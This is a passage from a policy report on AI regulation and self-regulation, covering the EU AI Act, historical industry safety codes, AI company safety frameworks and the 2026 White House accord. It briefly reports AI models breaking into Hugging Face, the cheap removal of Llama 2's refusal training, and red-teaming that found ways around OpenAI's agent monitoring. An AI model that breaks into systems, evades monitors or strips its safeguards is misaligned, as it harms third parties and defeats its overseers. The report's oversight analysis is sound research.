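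| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months |

Article 53 links these duties by requiring the developer to tell the software company enough to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet its own obligations. Article 25 also places duties on firms that supply tools, services or components for high-risk systems. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complicated than these fixed roles allow.

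Under Article 25, an employer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants.

A firm that retrains a model can also become a model provider, but only if the change is large enough, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide to the rules by the law firm CMS. The European Commission's guidance suggests a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. That is a poor measure of danger, since removing Llama 2's refusal training took only a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

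The duties for developers have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, have been postponed and will apply only from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For now, the Act therefore regulates the developer more than the firms that build on its model, the opposite of the arrangement that backfires in Laufer's game.

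That may change in December 2027, when the software company will have to meet safety requirements for its hiring tool. Most developers will still owe the company only information. Developers of models with systemic risk have to do more, but their duties concern large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, and unfair assessment of job applicants may not count as one. In that case, the law would set a minimum standard of fairness in hiring for the software company but none for the developer.

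Whether this backfires will depend partly on how strict the requirements for hiring tools turn out to be and on whether software companies can choose between models. If a developer's documentation showed that its model was bad at judging applicants, the software company could buy another one, and the developer would have a reason to improve its model.

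## Industries that wrote their own safety rules

A legislature can let an industry write its own safety rules. In the United States, geneticists, chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies and internet companies have all written their own. The nuclear industry became much safer, while members of the chemical industry's programme may have polluted more than they would have without it.

### Recombinant DNA

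In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg's group at Stanford University put off its experiments in 1971, but as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, the field soon made rapid breakthroughs anyway. One of them, by a student in Berg's group, made it much easier to join pieces of DNA.

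In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. According to the National Academies, they also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, to draw up guidelines. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work. Their main principle, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that precautions should match the estimated risk. A risky experiment might need both a sealed laboratory and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it.

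The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them stricter than the scientists' own recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. University committees reviewed the experiments. The NIH could withdraw a researcher's grants, as it did to Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's permission.

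The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, although other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to comply. A company without federal grants therefore had no funding to lose by ignoring them. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, had opened two months before the guidelines appeared. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone within its borders. Congress considered similar bills but passed none. Many companies followed the guidelines anyway, and *Pathogen Security* credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early.

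Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research. That is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because the experiments also turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules as it learned this. The episode is better evidence that a small profession can stop work for several months when its leaders ask. But the scientists relied on their own restraint for only about two years before a government agency took over the rules and made funding depend on following them.

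### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

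The members wrote six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up procedures and appoint specialists, but each company chose its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company also assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had expelled nobody by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

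King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants because they were large. Federal law required the plants to report their toxic chemical emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant its size in the same branch of the industry.

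Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis, which depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. That drop is not good evidence that the programme worked, because after 1990 the non-members began improving faster while the members went on improving at about their old rate.

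Firms chose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If the firms that joined found pollution hardest to reduce, they might have done even worse without the programme. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain how they dealt with this. If Dow Chemical joins because officials are pressing it to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, that pressure has no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes compared with similar plants, the programme is more likely to be the cause.

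*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. An earlier working paper version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no average effect, though some of its calculations showed an increase of 7% to 9%. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

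The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have had their own reasons to use what they learned about preventing explosions, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and appears on the news, while a little extra solvent from a chimney mostly affects the neighbours.

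The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after Responsible Care began. King and Lenox had warned that companies could protect a shared reputation by changing what people think of them, without becoming safer.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, which critics had wanted for years. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions either. The certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company can have one while setting modest goals. AI developers that hire external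 assessors could get the same result if the assessors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nine months later, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared stricter regulation and knew that another accident at a badly run plant could close well-run ones too. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

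The institute writes standards that go beyond the legal minimum and inspects every plant about once every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described these inspections in 2011, when it considered the institute as a model for the oil industry. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They watch operators at work and in simulated emergencies, and look at how managers deal with mistakes. The institute pays industry salaries, so it can hire people as skilled as those they inspect.

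Each plant then receives a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year the institute's president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A plant that gets a 5 shuts down, but none had received that grade since the late 1980s.

The grades also affect insurance. Nuclear operators insure their plants with a company they jointly own, which charges lower premiums for plants with good grades. An operator that left the institute would probably lose its coverage. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the cost of harm to the public. According to the trade magazine Oil and Gas Investor, the plant that has the accident covers about the first $300 million, and the whole industry is liable for more than $10 billion beyond that. With 104 reactors in 2010, the industry's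 share came to roughly $100 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, backs the institute. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute's inspectors began reporting serious problems in 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, and the institute sent more inspectors and increasingly severe letters. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry experts convened by the institute condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

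Safety improved a great deal after 1979. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) reports that the average radiation dose among exposed workers fell by more than 90%, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The institute's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC tightened its own oversight in the same years. Every reactor owner also joined at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did in the chemical industry.

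The system has had at least one frightening failure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had rated the plant in its best category shortly before. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost of a shutdown had influenced its staff.

The public cannot check the grades, because the institute keeps them secret so that plant staff will speak freely. It spent nine years in court defending this policy against the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. A review that the industry commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. The NRC can read the reports, which provides some outside oversight, but people who live near a plant have to trust the institute and the NRC.

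### The internet

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, partly to encourage websites to police themselves. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards, so a service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Under Section 230, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it can remove offensive material in good faith without losing that protection. But in 1997 a federal appeals court held that a service kept its immunity even if it was slow to remove a false post after the victim complained. A website could therefore moderate carefully or hardly at all and have the same immunity. The main exceptions to this immunity are federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, sex trafficking.

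In July 1997 the Clinton administration published a policy for online commerce whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. It asked companies to protect their customers' privacy through self-regulation, and warned that the government would reconsider if they failed. The Federal Trade Commission found in 1998 that only 14% of commercial websites told visitors anything about how they used personal information. By 2000 the figure was 88%, so the warning seems to have had some effect. But only 20% of the sites that collected such information even partly met all four of the commission's basic standards: notice, choice, access and security. The commission asked Congress for a privacy law that year, but dropped the request in 2001 under a new chairman.

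Some websites paid private firms to certify their privacy practices. The best known, TRUSTe, promised to recheck its customers every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping the check more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe's income came from the websites it was supposed to check, and visitors who saw its seal could not tell whether it had rechecked the site.

Europe also tried voluntary rules. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within a day. To test this, civil-society groups reported posts and counted how many the companies removed. The share removed rose from 28% in 2016 to 72% in early 2019, then fell to 64% by 2022. Much of the rise happened while Germany was passing and beginning to enforce a law with fines of up to €50 million, so not all of it can be credited to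 the voluntary code.

The EU then turned to law. Under its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, the largest platforms must assess the risks they create and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue, and in December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, of €120 million, to X. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. The campaign for it gained strength after the suicide of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose death a coroner linked partly to material she had seen online. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

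Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, use the early internet as an example of how first choices about a technology can shape it for decades. Defenders of Section 230 would agree and add that it let small websites grow without hiring many lawyers. That is probably true, but nobody knows how the internet would have developed under a slightly narrower immunity, such as one that ended when a website ignored a justified complaint. Section 230 probably doesn't protect AI companies from liability for what their own chatbots write, because it covers only material that somebody else provided.

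### When self-regulation worked

The four industries differed in how many people had to cooperate and in what happened to those who did not:

| Case | Who had to cooperate | What one member's failure could cost the others | Penalties | Threat of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly laboratories with public grants | Public trust and freedom to do research | Loss of grants, from 1976 | Strong in the late 1970s |
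| Chemicals | About 180 member firms, with many more outside | Reputation | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Pollution laws, which did not enforce the codes |
| Nuclear power | Every reactor owner, 26 companies in 2010 | Reputation, money and perhaps the right to operate | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, loss of insurance | Very strong, because the NRC could close a plant |
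| Internet | Millions of websites | Usually little | Usually none | Weak in the United States, stronger in Europe from about 2016 |

Nuclear power had all four advantages: few firms, a shared reputation, real penalties and a regulator that could step in. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but that was not enough. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the usual reasons self-regulation fails. Firms with bad records join to look better, members promise more than they do, and outsiders benefit from the industry's improved image without contributing. Penalties help with the first two problems, and compulsory membership helps with the third.

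Four cases are too few to prove that these conditions are necessary, and King and Lenox note that theirs is a single case. But the oil spill commission found the same pattern elsewhere. In 2004 American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The head of the agency responsible called it "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis. Power companies had also persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for coal ash. In 2008 a dam holding back the ash burst in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons.

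### Whether AI companies meet the conditions

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, fewer than the 26 that ran nuclear reactors. But the reactor owners hardly competed, because each served its own region. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran the nuclear industry's safety institute, listed this lack of competition, nearly identical technology and the absence of trade secrets among the reasons other industries might struggle to copy it. An engineer from Philadelphia could spend two weeks in a Georgia power plant without learning anything that would hurt its owner. But if an OpenAI engineer spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model, Anthropic might lose its lead.

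Developers can avoid this problem by using evaluators who work for no rival, as Anthropic and OpenAI have started to do. These evaluators will know less than a rival's engineers about running a frontier laboratory, though they may learn on the job. A club of American developers would also leave out the Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. Berg's 1971 pause failed for a similar reason, since other laboratories could carry on. The wider pause of 1974 lasted partly because nobody was selling a product yet, so scientists could delay their work without losing customers.

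Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry. This is plausible because a frightened public might demand limits on every frontier model. However, households could not switch to a different reactor after the 1979 accident, whereas a business that loses confidence in one AI model can move to another within days. A smaller accident at one developer could therefore help its rivals, which gives them less reason to prevent it. Developers might also respond to a shared reputation as the chemical industry partly did, by improving their image faster than their safety.

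AI companies fall furthest short on real penalties. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, has nothing like the nuclear industry's insurance rules, and a developer that left it could still sell its models. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, wants the law to require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they owned together. Each would then pay for the others' carelessness. The nuclear example supports his proposal, but nuclear insurers assessed reactors of a few known designs, whereas a frontier model may change several times a year. Competition law is already an obstacle to agreements on slowing down, and King and Lenox note that it also limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

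**A credible threat of law.** The US government showed with Claude Fable 5 that it can force a developer to withdraw a model. That should frighten developers, but it gives them little reason to follow an industry code, because no code protected Anthropic and the government had not said what would have. At Peach Bottom, the regulator acted on the same kinds of failings the institute had been trying to correct, so the other companies learned that satisfying the institute's inspectors was the best way to stay open. A government could create a similar incentive for AI developers by announcing in advance that it would inspect any that failed the industry's own review.

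Self-regulation also needs outsiders who can tell whether it is working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law had made chemical plants report their emissions since 1987, two years before the programme began. AI developers have no common measure of safety to report and no agreed way to count near misses. Compulsory incident reports would help even people who want the industry to write all its other rules, since they could use the reports to show that self-regulation was working.

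The difference between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry suggests that voluntary rules for AI are most likely to work on harms that developers would suffer themselves. A developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its model or a failure that takes its service offline, and it would benefit from sharing methods with its rivals. It has less reason to prevent harm to strangers. Voluntary rules are also more promising for frontier developers than for deployers. Like the websites of 1997, deployers are too numerous to meet as a group, and most would hardly notice if one of the others failed.

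## AI companies' own safety rules and voluntary promises

AI developers began writing their own safety rules in 2023. Each of the largest has published a safety framework, and groups of companies made joint promises in 2023, 2024 and 2026. For most of that time, the only penalty for breaking these rules or promises was criticism.

### How a safety framework works

For each danger it covers, a safety framework gives a test, a threshold and a promised response if a model crosses the threshold.

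Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was significant help to someone with basic scientific training in making a biological weapon. In one test, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63% (each ±13 points). Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards it had set out in advance, including classifiers for questions about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

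Many thresholds are hard to turn into a test. For example, OpenAI has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Nobody can measure that directly, so OpenAI's staff have to judge it from other evidence. Google DeepMind deals with part of the problem by setting alert levels below its thresholds, which gives it time to prepare.

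The three companies' frameworks differ in what they promise:

| | Anthropic (February 2026 version) | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves AI | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research |
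| Main response | Explain the risks and safeguards in regular public reports | Add safeguards before release, or during development for the gravest abilities | Argue in writing, before release, that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | The chief executive or a delegate, with board oversight | Internal review bodies |

All three companies also left themselves room to respond to less careful rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model. It must first confirm this, announce the change and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These clauses make sense for a company that expects to achieve nothing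 by holding back alone, but they mean that one careless developer can lead several others to loosen their rules.

The law can sometimes hold a company to its safety framework. A US company that says it follows a policy and doesn't may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act on that, as it did against the privacy certifier TRUSTe. But if a company says only that it "aims" to do something, failing to do it rarely breaks the promise, and the company can usually rewrite a firmer promise before breaking it.

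### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, promised that the company would stop training more powerful models or delay their release if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the required safeguards. This unusually firm promise didn't depend on what anyone else did.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment on when it would delay AI development. Under the new version, the company would delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise, it promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish more about its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if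 careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that its tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had done little, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security by itself.

The argument about rivals is plausible, and Amodei made the same one seven months later when he called for the whole industry to pace itself. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. It had hoped they would copy its policy and governments would then make something like it compulsory. The first hope partly came true. OpenAI published a framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, but neither copied the unconditional promise to stop. By 2026 Anthropic's models were also much closer to the abilities that might have required it to stop.

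Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. He thought the new emphasis on public reporting was useful, but worried that without a fixed stopping point, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A company that explains its risks every few months gives outsiders more to criticise than one that publishes a threshold and says little until it reaches it, but without the threshold they no longer have a clear way to say that the company has broken its promise.

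### OpenAI's framework, clause by clause

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed reading of a single framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They took the clauses addressed to the chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and graded how strongly each clause supports or restricts an action. A clause can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, or it can discourage or refuse one. To see which dangers the framework covers, they compared it with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk that MIT researchers had compiled from the literature.

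OpenAI's three priorities were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework has no systematic tests for most of the 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, discrimination and unhealthy dependence on chatbots. OpenAI tests for some of these under other policies, so this gap reflects the framework's purpose more than the company's work as a whole.

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides what resources testing gets, and may reject the group's advice or act without it. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework does not guarantee any of the many precautions it requests.

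That conclusion is partly true by definition. One reason they give is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that test no voluntary policy could require anything. They also say that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium-level dangerous abilities, citing its removal of the labels "low" and "medium" from the framework. "Tolerates" would be fairer, since OpenAI said those labels had played no practical part in its decisions.

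They also wrongly describe Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as one of the leaders of the board committee that oversees him, which would badly weaken the committee. Altman had left it in September 2024, when OpenAI put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, in charge. In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained assurances about the committee, including that it could halt a release. This check is stronger than anything in the framework because OpenAI made these commitments to officials who can take it to court.

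### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House. For example, they promised to have outsiders attack their models before release, protect the models' weights from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and report what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The original seven meant the promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

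Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each promise into specific actions and gave a company points for every action it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

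A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero, so the 17% may be unfair to some companies. The study measures what companies disclose better than what they do. But the public has no other way to tell whether a company has kept this kind of promise, and most of the companies disclosed almost nothing that would help.

Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them agreed to publish safety frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February. The signatories included Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and their number later grew to 20. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

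Several companies met the deadline. xAI published only a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none quantified the risk they would accept or specified what would make them pause development.

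SaferAI's standard is demanding, because AI developers have few past accidents to learn from, while airline regulators have decades of them. But the missing pause conditions matter for the Seoul promise itself, because no one can show that a company failed to stop if it never said when it would. The Seoul companies produced documents that hardly existed two years earlier, and California and the EU have since built legal duties on them, but the companies did much less to settle what level of danger would be too high.

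### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The other executives who signed were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but their companies didn't sign. Ten weeks later Microsoft called for mandatory testing.

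The whole accord takes fewer than 400 words. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out its four steps. Each company should:

1. set up "robust internal controls" to track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, and to stop them from launching cyberattacks;
2. give a dedicated team the job of managing those controls;
3. have an external auditor verify that the controls work;
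4. form an independent board committee to oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The summer's break-ins clearly influenced the text. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Several signatories already had most of these controls, including OpenAI, which had them when its models broke into Hugging Face.

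The accord contains no penalties, and at first had no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", while Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish a company that broke it. He pointed out that an audit would not prevent another break-in, but he also thought companies could not easily ignore a public promise while calls for regulation were growing.

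The accord's last paragraph leaves open the possibility that its steps might one day become law. But on the day he signed it, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). His June executive order on AI had already ruled out mandatory licensing and kept the government's review of unreleased models voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the president started at the bottom by asking the industry to behave well, and announced that he didn't intend to escalate. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 suggest that he might escalate anyway, but in a way that companies couldn't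 predict.

The dates came later. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as reported by Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 3 December members of the force met the six companies, which agreed to a timetable:

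| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

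The timetable makes the accord much easier to check, since anyone will be able to ask Meta or Nvidia in January for the name of its auditor. It is less useful for judging the quality of the audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own "minimum internal standards", so an auditor might confirm that a company has met a very low standard. Much the same happened when outside certifiers joined the chemical industry's programme. The wording on boards is weaker still. The companies "will aim to" have the committees meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

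An independent committee also has less power at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so a committee there could advise him but would find it hard to overrule him.

One of the force's vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its safety controls with an official who has fought to remove its other limits. Nothing suggests that Michael has used the accord to press for their removal, but because the arrangement is informal, the company has no procedure to invoke if he does. A statute would at least define, for both sides, what he could ask for.

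### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders access before the December deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR now had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

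OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a public authority, which can order the bank to change its conduct and can return without an invitation, but METR has neither power. METR has one advantage over TRUSTe in that it has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

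Two reports from October 2026 give some idea of how useful this access is. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

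This verdict is more worrying than "low risk" sounds, because the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than readers of that version would suppose. The redactions may have been justified, since details of a monitoring gap could help someone exploit it, but the public has to take METR's word for what they contained.

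The other report, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined the software that OpenAI uses to watch AI agents working inside the company. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for ways around it and found several. They also found that, when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR may not deserve all the credit for this change, because the Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI plenty of reason to improve its monitoring.

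Both companies let METR publish findings that embarrassed them, which is good evidence that voluntary access can produce honest criticism. However, these were the two companies that offered the most access, and the evidence covers only a few months in which neither had to choose between an assessor's advice and an important release.

### When a safety promise becomes a cartel

A company runs no risk under competition law when it writes its own framework, but it may when it makes an agreement with rivals. The subscribers who sued four AI companies on 18 September 2026 over the alleged slowdown pact are trying to show that the companies made such an agreement.

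The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove a violation can recover three times their losses. A subscriber might argue that she would have had a better chatbot for the same $20 a month if the companies hadn't agreed to hold back. She would first have to prove the agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot rest only on rivals behaving alike. Altman's response to Amodei goes a little beyond similar behavior, because he publicly committed OpenAI to a step Amodei had proposed. But that step, admitting outside evaluators, doesn't by itself keep any product off the market.

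On 28 September, ten days after the suit, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The halt was lawful if OpenAI decided alone, but could have been evidence of a cartel if OpenAI had stopped because Anthropic and Google promised to wait as well.

The companies also can't count on safety as a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price because they feared that cheap work would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, holding that Congress had chosen competition and an industry couldn't exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. They could instead try to show that a particular standard makes the market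 work better, for instance by letting customers compare products, and courts are more open to that.

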